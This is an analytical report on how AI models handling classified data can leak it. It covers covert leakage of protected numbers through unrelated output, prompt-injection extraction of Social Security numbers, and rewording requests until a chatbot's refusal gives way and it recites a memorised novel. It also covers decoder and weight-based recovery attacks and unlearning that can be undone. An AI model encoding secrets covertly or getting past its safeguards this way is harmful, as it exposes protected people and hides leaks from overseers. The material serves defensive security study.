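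After 10 digits, the chance that a particular innocent digit hasn't appeared is about 31%, so two or three innocent digits will probably be missing along with the 7. After 50 digits, that chance is only about 0.3%, and the chance that any of the nine innocent digits is missing is at most 2.5%. Anyone who reads 50 digits without a 7 can therefore be fairly sure that the secret is 7.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, though this came mostly from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. When the researchers gave a model several numbers of the same length and told it to protect only one, the decoders recovered that one and did no better than chance on the others.

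Suppression probably explains only part of the leakage. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it avoided its secrets less strongly, still writing its two-digit secrets at 37% of the rate expected by chance. Suppression also doesn't explain how a decoder can identify a digit from text with all the digits removed.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect on some models. One version, a long formal policy like one a security office might write, called the number "classified information" and forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode it. Under this policy a decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right, compared with 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under "The secret is [number]. Keep it private." GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every version. The researchers had trained the decoder only on the standard instruction, so unfamiliar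 wording might explain some of the low scores, but not the high ones.

A second team found the opposite. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, hid four-digit PINs in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. From one list of ten even numbers written by the model, they could tell 79% of the time which of five instructions it had received (four with different PINs and one with none). Telling the model not to let the PIN affect its numbers cut this to 60%, and warning it of an audit for leaks cut it to 44%, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. The two teams used different models and wordings, so both results may be right, but neither team found wording that reliably stops the leak.

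### What an attacker would need

To repeat the four-digit result on Opus, an attacker would need about 200,000 answers to train the decoder. These would cost about $5,000 at August 2026 prices, which is not much for an intelligence service. The attacker would collect them from the public version of the model, so they would not appear in the target's logs. The attack would then take only four requests, one per digit.

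The attacker would also have to know the secret's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The model's instructions would have to name the value to protect, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid. The attacker would need to know which model the target uses and have access to it, although decoders trained on one leaky model worked partially on others. A version built for government customers might differ enough to make the attack fail.

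Realistic clutter sometimes makes a secret harder to recover. When the researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction to one line of a memory file, surrounded by other numbers, full recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus but stayed around 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For now, the method threatens access codes, radio frequencies and dates more than the identity of a source, because it assumes a finite list of possible secrets, and no such list exists for secrets in free text. An agency could also avoid much of the danger by keeping codes out of the model's instructions.

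Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need a trained decoder. Bhardwaj and colleagues put each candidate PIN into the model's instructions and calculated how probable the observed lists would be if that PIN were the real one. With about 20 lists per secret, they picked the right PIN out of 10,000 in 24 of 50 cases and had it among their top five guesses in 36. They had first discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of it, or a number that differed from it by one digit.

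An attacker who can also slip instructions to the model, as in the prompt injection attacks on assistants, can extract much longer secrets. Fairoze and colleagues got Opus to reveal nine-digit Social Security numbers through the number of exclamation marks in its replies.

### Noninterference

These models lack a property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second group can see. For any sequence of commands, removing the first group's uses of those commands must leave the second group's output exactly the same.

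Suppose that officers with Secret clearances book trucks through the same system as a clerk who has no such clearance. An officer reserves the last truck for a secret move. The clerk then asks for a truck and sees "none available". The clerk hasn't seen any classified text, but the system fails the test because it would have offered the clerk a truck without the officer's command.

This version of the test suits a machine that always gives the same output for the same commands. Gray (1992), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, extended it to systems that make random choices. Two answers from such a system can differ by luck, so the test has to compare probabilities. For a language model with a secret in its context window, it becomes:

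P(answers | requests, secret is *s*) = P(answers | requests, secret is *t*)

This must hold for every series of requests, every series of answers and every pair of possible secrets *s* and *t*, so the distribution of answers is the same whatever the secret. Someone could collect a million answers from a system that passes and learn nothing about the secret from them.

Four simple machines show how this relates to randomness. Each holds a secret digit, and a user asks each for a digit:

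| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Always writes 7 | Writes 7, unless the secret is 7, in which case it writes 3 |
| **Random** | Picks evenly among all ten digits | Picks evenly among the nine digits that are not the secret |

The deterministic machine that fails involves no chance, yet a user who reads "3" immediately knows the secret. Setting a model's temperature to zero could make it this kind of machine. ISOO's description of a "closed" AI system, whose output is consistent for identical inputs, fits both deterministic machines. A consistent output can still reveal the secret, because the secret is one of the inputs.

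The random machine that passes writes the secret digit a tenth of the time. That would probably alarm a security officer, who might install a filter to delete any answer containing the secret. The filter would turn this machine into the one that fails. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write a protected number at the normal rate, which might work for short codes. They don't know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list every phrase the model should treat normally.

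### Whether randomness is to blame

Randomness can even protect a secret. Gray and Syverson (1998) noted in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* that random choices can add noise that slows or stops illicit communication between classification levels. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this by adding random noise to the scores from which Qwen picks its digits. Without the noise, the model revealed four of six PINs. With moderate noise it revealed one, and with more noise it revealed none. The noise modestly reduced the quality of its ordinary text. Six PINs is a very small test, and the clean and noisy versions also differed in numerical precision.

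Without randomness, an attacker who had the weights might need only one answer. They could run the same request with each of the 10,000 PINs and keep those that reproduced the answer exactly.

When asked for integers from 1 to 10, Qwen wrote nearly identical lists, and the recovery method did no better than guessing. The lists were safe because they were nearly the same whatever the PIN was. This doesn't show that a model is safe whenever its output has little randomness. A model that wrote a different fixed list for each PIN would have no randomness and would still leak badly.

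The strongest argument against randomness concerns models that enforce security. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) begin with the *trusted computing base*, the part of a system on which the security of everything else depends. Engineers normally build it from parts that behave the same way every time. If a language model decides who may see a file and wrongly grants access 1% of the time, an attacker can keep asking until it does. Christodorescu and colleagues think building provable defences on such a base may be impossible.

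Christodorescu and colleagues are right to distrust that guard, but switching off its randomness wouldn't make it trustworthy. A deterministic guard that misjudges 1% of requests would give the same answer whenever a request was repeated, so an attacker who was refused would reword the request, and any wording that worked would work every time. They also object that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a rule, and that attackers can search efficiently for harmless-looking inputs that defeat it, and both objections still apply at temperature zero.

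A proof in *Conflux* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It concerns *deterministic* defences that decide whether to allow an action using only the user's request and what the model sees or produces. If the model may behave in any way, no such defence can guarantee that it will block every unauthorised action. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the model, where the action is authorised in only one. The defence cannot tell them apart, so information about who has permission for what has to come from outside the model.

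So the critics are right that these models are not neutral as to information. The reason is that the answers depend on the secret, which they can do with or without randomness, so probability is not the cause.

A defender could fairly object that noninterference is too strict a requirement. Gray and Syverson wrote that real systems are too complex to be ideally secure and still work adequately. The truck-booking system also fails to meet the requirement, and most agencies would use it anyway.

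### Marking every answer at the highest level seen

The best response to the experiment is to accept that the model leaks, mark everything it writes at the level of the most sensitive material it has been given, and show its output only to people cleared for that level. If the hidden number is Secret and everyone in the enclave may read Secret material, they can't learn anything from a pattern in a list of random numbers that they aren't entitled to know. The agency doesn't have to know why the pattern is there or trust the model's maker.

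Officials already treat paper documents in much the same way. Under federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a document's overall marking must match that of its most highly classified portion. A paraphrase of Secret material also stays Secret until security officials decide otherwise, according to ClearanceJobs. ISOO's notice on AI directs agencies to follow the existing rules but has no instructions for marking what a model writes.

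Designers of AI agents have adopted a similar rule from *information-flow control*, a branch of computer security that labels data and keeps the labels attached as programs use it. *SPA* (2026) describes how Microsoft's FIDES system combines the labels of everything the model has been shown into one label for its whole context. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the rule is this broad because nobody can yet trace which inputs affected which words of an answer, so the only safe assumption is that every input affected every word.

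Inside an enclave where everyone may read everything, this reply works except for compilation, where the combined information may need a higher level than any the model has seen. Noninterference doesn't cover compilation either. Goguen and Meseguer expressly left out the inference of forbidden facts from permitted ones, which they called the aggregation problem. An agency could mark some combinations one level higher, but someone would have to think of them in advance.

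#### The cost in over-classification

Suppose 5% of the files in a document store are Secret, the rest are unclassified, and the model fetches ten files at random to answer each question. The chance that at least one is Secret is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it fetches 30 files, the chance is about 79%, so most answers would be Secret. If staff save those answers in the same store, the share of Secret files grows, and so does the share of Secret answers.

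Security researchers call this *label explosion*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything", which defeats the purpose of labels. It also notes that cautious restrictions can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, including those that require releasing selected sensitive information.

The rule is also much stricter than the one for people. If it applied to them, an analyst who spent the morning on Top Secret files would have to mark an email about lunch Top Secret. In practice, the analyst may send that email as unclassified, because the government trusts the analyst to leave the files out of it.

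#### Need to know

A single level per enclave does not enforce need to know. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, uses finer labels that list the permitted readers, and lets data leave only if every recipient may read it.

When a model combines documents, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If the model also uses a third report that only Ana and Dev may read, nobody may read the summary.

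An agency can avoid that outcome by giving the model only documents that the person asking may read. That person is then cleared to read any answer, and the model has no secrets in its context to leak to them. This is probably the best practical protection within an enclave. Sharing the answer is harder, because each colleague may have different permissions. The protection also depends on accurate lists of who may read what, and these are hard to maintain because need to know is a judgment about someone's current work, which can change in an afternoon.

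#### Release to lower levels

Governments can't keep all their information at the highest classification level. They brief allies, warn airlines and answer reporters, often with information drawn from secret files. Strict noninterference forbids such releases because they are meant to let secret information affect what outsiders see. Someone has to decide which parts can be released, and a reviewer usually reads the text first.

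A reviewer who reads a page of random numbers, or an unclassified email with no secret in it, will find nothing to remove, and neither will software that searches for forbidden words. But an attacker who receives enough approved releases might still recover a protected code.

If a release doesn't need any secret material, staff can write it in a new session that contains only unclassified documents. The model's answers then can't depend on the secret, unless the secret is in its weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the same kind of separation for passwords and sensitive records. Separation doesn't help when a warning to airlines has to draw on a Secret report. The agency must then either trust a review that can miss such a leak or have a person write the warning.

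### Giving labels more precision

Some of the best current work tries to measure how much each part of the input affected an answer. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) slightly alter the numbers that represent one passage inside the model and calculate how much the probabilities of the next token change. If the probabilities hardly change, little information has flowed from that passage. In an example much like David C's job application, the method attributed 82 bits of influence to the instruction hidden in the CV and 27 to the employer's hiring rules.

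An agency could use such a measurement to mark an answer Secret only if a Secret passage had affected it appreciably. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the method caught nearly all the flows it should have. Štorek and colleagues also have a computer-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't underestimate the flow. However, the proof covers small changes around one prompt, and swapping one secret for another is a larger change. An agency would also have to set a threshold, and many small flows below it could add up. In their trial runs, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered no PINs from three lists but half of them from 20 lists.

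Another approach keeps the blunt labels but adds a check before anything is released. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats an agent's whole context as secret once the agent reads a secret record, then uses a separate checker to decide whether each message is safe to send. Its tests found very little leakage. The labels cover hidden patterns because they apply regardless of what the text says, but the checker relies on the text and might approve a message whose choice of numbers gives away a code.

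Agents can also reveal a secret by what they do. Suppose an agent reads a Secret file and orders extra food from a public canteen only if the file mentions a ship's arrival. The order contains nothing secret, but the canteen learns about the ship. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the FIDES guarantee doesn't cover this kind of information flow. The paper presents a small programming language for agents that tracks such flows, and proves a form of noninterference for every program written in it. The proof treats the model as a component and covers the code that calls it, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

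Other teams try to make the model itself respect permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about the user's permission labels before it answers, and *Permit* (2026) adjusts the model's internal representations to match what the user may see. Both address a weakness of document-level controls, which restrict what a model may read but not how it uses that information. They may prevent many careless disclosures, but they still rely on the model's behaviour. In the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, every model that leaked its number had also refused to reveal it.

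Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, go further by giving each user a different version of the same model. They divided a small model's computation into 84 parts that an administrator can turn down separately, and looked for settings that removed its knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking. The effect of the chosen settings shrank by half or more on fresh test questions, and for hacking it reversed. Combining two users' restrictions mostly preserved the security of each but sometimes seriously damaged the model's usefulness, even when each set was harmless alone. The guarantees hold only on average over a chosen set of questions, and Vanagas and colleagues leave protection against a worst-case attacker as an open problem.

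## The plan to train models on classified data

An agency can keep a file from a user by keeping it out of the model's context window, but this doesn't work if the model learned the file's contents in training. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, inside secure environments set up for the work.

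The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the training would make sensitive intelligence, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, part of the models themselves for the first time. Until then, models had been allowed to process classified data but had not been trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the companies' staff would need security clearances to see any of it. The department also planned to test how well the models performed with unclassified data before using classified data.

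The government's ownership of the data doesn't determine who would own the trained weights, which would combine a company's most valuable product with government secrets. If the two sides later fell out, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did, the company would have difficulty taking its model back.

### Why an agency would want this

A model trained on the open internet knows very little about particular national security work. Feldman points out in *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article in a national security law journal, that further training on an agency's own data can teach the model about that work. The main alternative is retrieval, in which the model is given relevant documents when it answers a question, but this adds delay, needs a well-kept database and may not perform as well.

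Suppose a navy wants a model to read sonar operators' notes and suggest which submarine they probably heard. With retrieval, the software can fetch five old notes that resemble the new one. Fine-tuning on 50,000 notes could teach the model what the operators' abbreviations mean and which details they tend to get wrong. Most of that is skill the navy might not mind every sailor having. But the notes also record where the submarines were, and the model may learn that too.

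### What has happened since March

As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor any company seems to have announced that such training has begun. In September Vincent reported that officials had started using "military-tuned" models, but the tuning probably didn't involve classified data. The officials who described the models were using GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, and security rules would keep a model trained on classified data off that network.

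A company can train a model to refuse less often by using invented requests instead of classified data. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Scale AI also made an older model, Defense Llama, without operational secrets. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama on military doctrine, the laws of war and guides for intelligence staff, and Feldman describes the model as already in use on classified networks.

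The contracts behind today's classified tools don't settle the matter either. They began in July 2025 as prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about them, but many are heavily redacted, so any terms about training could have been redacted too.

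NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, may be a step toward training models on classified data. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, the memo tells agencies to set up classified AI enclaves. An agency could use such an enclave to train a model or just to run one, so this is weak evidence that the plan is going ahead.

### Reading a secret and learning it

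Suppose a report contains the sentence "The frigate's sonar fails below eight degrees". Training a model on the report changes the model's weights, which merely reading it does not. The training software gives the model the start of the sentence and checks the probability *p* that the model assigns to the next word. The error is −ln *p*, so if the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After several passes, *p* might reach 0.9 and the error might fall to about 0.1.

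Each nudge may change billions of weights by a tiny amount, and the same weights also help the model write recipes and translate French. The sentence has no location of its own in the model, which makes it hard to control afterwards:

| | The model reads the report | The model trains on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Who might learn the secret | People whose sessions include the report | Anyone who uses the model |
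| What permission checks can do | Withhold the report from a user | Withhold the whole model |
| What a thief gets by copying the weights | A model without the secret | A model that may reveal it |
| How staff remove the secret | Delete the report, saved chats and logs | Retrain the model or restrict it |

The navy could respond by training one model per compartment, so that only people cleared for the submarine files could use the submarine model. That would work, but a model trained on only one compartment can't connect that material with anything in the others, and making such connections is one reason analysts want AI.

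### How researchers measure memorisation

Models don't remember most of what they train on word for word. When a model can reproduce a particular training passage, researchers say it has *memorised* the passage, and getting the passage out is called *extraction*. A common test has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens.
3. Let it continue, choosing the likeliest token each time.
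4. Count the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

Feldman cites the paper that made this test standard, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues published in 2023. They estimated that GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the data, and prompt length.

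The test misses passages that the model would produce only some of the time. Researchers find these by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will write the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and someone who asks 134 times has an even chance of seeing it at least once. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the chance per attempt is less than one in a thousand trillion, too low for repeated asking to be practical.

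Secrets can be much shorter than 50 tokens. The number in the sonar report is a single word, and a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 will disclose it nine times out of ten.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied the probability method to whole books. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's larger models, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost completely.

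Commercial chatbots have extra training and filters meant to prevent this. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get past these safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each chatbot the opening of a book, asked it to carry on, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%, without any trick to get past a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced about 96% after the researchers varied the wording of the request until one version worked. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

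All four models are now out of date, and their makers may have improved the safeguards. But the results show that several leading companies sold models that had whole books stored in their weights, with safeguards that outsiders could get around.

Harry Potter is an extreme case, because the internet contains so many copies of it and quotations from it. A model is far less likely to reproduce verbatim a patrol report that appears only once in its training data. In 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as one that appeared once.

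Attackers also need some text to start from. They could guess the opening of a famous novel, but an outsider usually won't know how a secret report begins. An insider may have a good idea because official reports follow templates. A cleared user who types the standard heading for a report on a particular base has already supplied much of the prompt.

These tests count only copied text. A model that never reproduces a sentence of a report could still tell a user, in its own words, that the frigate's sonar doesn't work in cold water. So a low extraction rate is encouraging evidence that the model won't quote its training data, but weaker evidence that it won't reveal the information in it.

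### Cleaning up a spill in the weights

After an ordinary spillage, staff can trace and delete the copies. But if a Top Secret report gets into a Secret model's training data by mistake, deleting it from the data doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

The dependable remedy is to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on the report, which needn't mean starting from scratch. If engineers saved a copy of the weights before each month's fine-tuning, and the report was in the March batch, they could go back to the copy saved before March's fine-tuning and repeat the later training without the report. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, which engineers can delete. A careful agency could recover from many spills at a moderate cost, but it would first have to find the mistake. It would also have to check every answer the model had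 written since March, and any other model trained on those answers.

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove data from a trained model without fully retraining it. In an approach Bourtoule and colleagues described in 2021, engineers split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers by vote. To remove a document, they retrain only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

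Other methods give the finished model a little more training to make it forget, but the forgetting can be shallow. In a 2024 paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger applied existing methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others, so the information must still have been in the weights. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model this way, though an ordinary user couldn't.

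If retraining is too expensive, the agency can reclassify the model as Top Secret and move it to a Top Secret network. This keeps the secret information from uncleared readers, but everyone on the Secret network loses access to the model because of one report.

### The 2024 guidance and Feldman's objection

US intelligence agencies already have a rule about training on sensitive data, though it is meant to protect Americans' privacy. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, issued interim guidance applying those procedures to large AI models.

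An agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the personal data in its training set, as long as the agency can't access that data in its original form. But if the agency trains the model on information that the procedures cover, it must follow its rules on "use, querying, retention, and dissemination" and consult its lawyers and its chief AI officer beforehand. It must also coordinate with the Justice Department if the information came from court-supervised surveillance. The guidance also treats prompts to the resulting model as potential queries of the data behind it.

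The office promised to revisit the guidance every six months but has published no revision, according to Feldman. It isn't clear whether NSPM-11 replaced the guidance.

Feldman argues that the procedures make sense for databases and break down when agencies apply them to weights. The Defense Department's version shows how:

- **Retention.** Staff may keep information about Americans that they haven't yet evaluated for at most five years. A database can delete a record on its expiry date, but a model that learned from the record might have to go entirely. If a model had trained on 100,000 such records with dates spread evenly over the five years, about 55 would expire every day.
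- **Dissemination.** Staff may share such information only with people who need it. Everyone who used the model would apparently need permission to see all of its training data, possibly millions of documents, even if the model never repeated any of it.
- **Querying.** A search of unevaluated data needs a narrow purpose and a written justification. On a literal reading, an analyst who asked the model to correct the grammar of an email would be searching intelligence files.

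Feldman predicts that cautious agencies will give up on training their own models and either buy commercial ones they can't inspect or rely on retrieval. The article proposes a safe harbour that would exempt a model from these duties if its developers show that it doesn't memorise its training data, test it hard and filter its output. In the longer run, "compliance should attach to what the user sees", whatever the model was trained on.

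The guidance says that the rules apply "where applicable", which an agency could read as permission to skip the ones that make no sense for a model. Feldman doubts that a careful government lawyer would rely on that reading.

The mismatch is real, especially for retention, but it supports more than one conclusion. Feldman infers that the rules should change. One could also infer that information with a five-year limit shouldn't go into a model, because nobody can remove it afterward. Whoever promises to delete information can't store it in a way that makes deletion impossible and then object that the promise was written for a different kind of storage.

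Judging a model only by what its users see can also miss leaks. Users of a well-behaved model may never see a secret that a thief could extract from a stolen copy of the weights. And as the experiments with hidden numbers showed, an answer can reveal something that no reader would notice.

### Whether the risk is manageable

Feldman's case depends on the claim that the risk of a model repeating its training data is "increasingly manageable". Feldman concedes that none of the available safeguards is perfect but argues that together they make the risk low. These safeguards are filtering the output, attacking the model before release to find leaks, keeping logs, and a mathematical method called differential privacy.

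Filters work best on information with a recognisable form. *PrivacyScalpel*, one of the studies Feldman cites, altered models trained on Enron emails and reduced leakage of email addresses from about 5% to zero, with almost no loss of usefulness. But email addresses are easy to recognise because they all contain an @ sign. A statement that a frigate will be in port on Thursday has no such marker. It could be secret or come from a tourist brochure, and a filter would need access to the secret information to tell which.

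The book experiments are evidence against relying on filters and advance testing alone. Google, xAI and Anthropic all had strong commercial and legal reasons to keep their chatbots from reciting novels, and outsiders still extracted a novel from them. Feldman writes that "a properly designed model cannot reproduce specific training records on demand". If that is right, these companies did not design their models properly, and an agency that trains its own model may not do better.

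Logs are more useful on a closed network than on a public website. Extracting a long document takes many requests, and an analyst who repeatedly asks the model to continue late at night is fairly easy to notice. But logs don't help much when the model reveals a secret in one ordinary answer to an honest question.

So Feldman is probably right about names, addresses and similar personal details, the article's main concern, provided that agencies combine the safeguards. The claim doesn't extend to classified facts in general, although Feldman doesn't say that it does. For those facts, differential privacy is the most promising of the four safeguards, because its guarantee doesn't depend on identifying which facts are secret.

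### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *S*:

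P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so the model can't learn anything from the record. At ε = 1 the record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Developers of language models normally use a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny term, δ (delta), to the right-hand side.

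The training software works out how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the changes for a batch of records and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one record was included, but the model can still learn patterns that many records share.

Suppose a model trained without a certain report would correctly guess the village where missiles are stored in one answer out of 100,000. If the agency adds the report to the training data and trains with differential privacy at ε = 1, the chance can rise to at most 2.7 in 100,000. The report is well protected, even from an attacker who has the model's weights.

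#### When ten reports contain the same fact

Now suppose that ten reports mention the missile store. Removing one report can change the probability by a factor of at most e, removing a second can change it by another factor of e, and so on. Between the data with all ten reports and the data with none, the limit is:

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

The model's chance of naming the village could therefore rise from one in 100,000 to as much as about 22%. The true figure might be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak. To restore the factor of 2.7 for all ten reports together, the agency would have to set ε to 0.1 for each, which requires much more noise.

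This is a serious problem for intelligence work, where important facts recur across many documents. A report on a missile store goes into a daily briefing, then an assessment for ministers, a target list and a dozen emails. Removing exact duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation considerably. But officials will describe the missile store in different words, and software that looks for copied text won't link their descriptions.

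The agency could instead treat all the documents that mention the missile store as a single record. Somebody would then have to find every document that mentions or even hints at the store, and do the same for every other secret.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025, from scratch with ε = 2, counting each stretch of 1,024 tokens as a record. Google's researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of training passages and detected no memorisation. However, it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google also warned that the model could still provide a fact that appeared in many training sequences. At ε = 2, a fact that appears in ten sequences weakens the limit to a factor of about 485 million. An agency would lose less ability by starting with a capable commercial model and adding noise only when fine-tuning on its own data, but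 repeated facts would weaken the guarantee in the same way.

Differential privacy could still protect some of the most sensitive details. If the name of a source in Moscow appears in only one file, a model trained with a low ε will almost certainly not learn it. The guarantee is weakest for facts that many reports repeat, and those are often the facts the agency wants the model to learn. A model that has learned them has to stay on a network where every user is allowed to know them.

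A safer version of the Pentagon's plan would use training to teach the model skills and keep secret facts in a document store for retrieval. The department intends to start with unclassified data, which could show whether this approach works well enough. If a model trained on unclassified manuals and exercise reports reads sonar notes nearly as well as one trained on classified ones, the navy has little reason to put its submarines' positions into the model's weights.

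## Using AI to mark and summarise classified information

Permission checks work only if the markings are right. A database that blocks a clerk from Secret files will still let the clerk open one that somebody marked unclassified by mistake. The Pentagon plans to use AI to mark files, and the CIA plans to use it to help write the reports that senior officials read. Both jobs reduce the original material to a label or a page of conclusions, which most readers will never check against the original.

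### What the Pentagon ordered

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), he wants a small-scale deployment within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will eventually become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, in which a designated official first decides that information needs protection. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) appeared on November 24, so the department seems to have moved quickly.

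"Reference" could mean two different things. ACME might store officials' decisions for everyone else to look up. Or it might propose the decisions, which would fit Feinberg's description of it as an "automated security classification capability". A designated official would still have to approve each proposal, but an official who approves 300 in a morning exercises little judgement over each one.

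A digital library of *security classification guides* would make them easier to compare. Officials write these guides to list which facts about a programme are secret and at what level. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, complained in 2025 that the guides are usually on paper, so their authors can't compare them. Some are so ambiguous that the same document could be unclassified or Top Secret, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. Beauchamp wanted a database showing when each fact is classified at each level, and the Air Force had begun building a tool called Battering Ram to digitise the guides. If the guide for a missile lists its range as Secret and the guide for the ship that carries it lists the same range as unclassified, a database could reveal the contradiction in seconds.

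It is hard to tell how much of ACME exists. Feinberg's memo describes it as something the Air Force created. But Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that on August 28 the Air Force was still asking companies for information about such a system, and gave them a week to reply. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which AI models the pilot would use.

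### Why officials want it

Feinberg blamed the current procedures for incorrect classifications, data that other units can't access, and slow releases that reduce public trust in the department. According to the Air Force's notice, hundreds of officials were making original classification decisions with outdated software, error rates were high, and over-classification was frequent. The notice also described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

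Complaints about over-classification date back to at least 1956, when a Defense Department commission called the secrecy system overloaded (Klein, 2024, *AI and Declassification*). The incentives haven't changed much since then. Marking a patrol route unclassified could end an officer's career, while marking a canteen menu Secret will probably have no consequences for the officer. The volume of records has also grown, from 4 terabytes of digital records in the Clinton presidential library to 250 in the Obama library. Officials must review classified records after 25 years, so Obama's will start to fall due in 2034.

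Over-classification can also keep information from allies who need it to coordinate with US forces, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop. He thought the vast majority of information is not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. If so, a program could safely take over a lot of dull work, provided it can recognise the exceptions.

### How well similar programs have done

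No accuracy figure for ACME seems to be public. The best evidence comes from the State Department, which has used AI since 2022 to review old diplomatic cables for release. Its staff trained a model on reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. An official told Government Executive (2023) that the model's decisions matched human reviewers' decisions about 96% of the time.

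The model scores each cable from 0 (similar to cables that reviewers released) to 1 (similar to cables they kept secret). It marks a cable for release if the score is below 0.10 and as exempt if the score is above 0.90. People read the rest.

Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, describe what happened when the department used the model on its 1998 cables. Reviewers checked a sample of its decisions, the team retrained it on the corrections, and reviewers checked again:

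| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cables the model left for people to decide | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers' agreement with "release" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Reviewers' agreement with "keep secret" | 86.9% | 58.1% |

The department attributed the 58.1% to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, and fixed the problem by reminding them of the policy. So these percentages measure agreement with people who may be wrong. The comparison exposed the reviewers' mistake, which is a point in the model's favour. But if Pentagon officials over-classify as often as the Air Force believes, a model trained on their past decisions will probably learn to over-classify too, and do it more consistently than they did.

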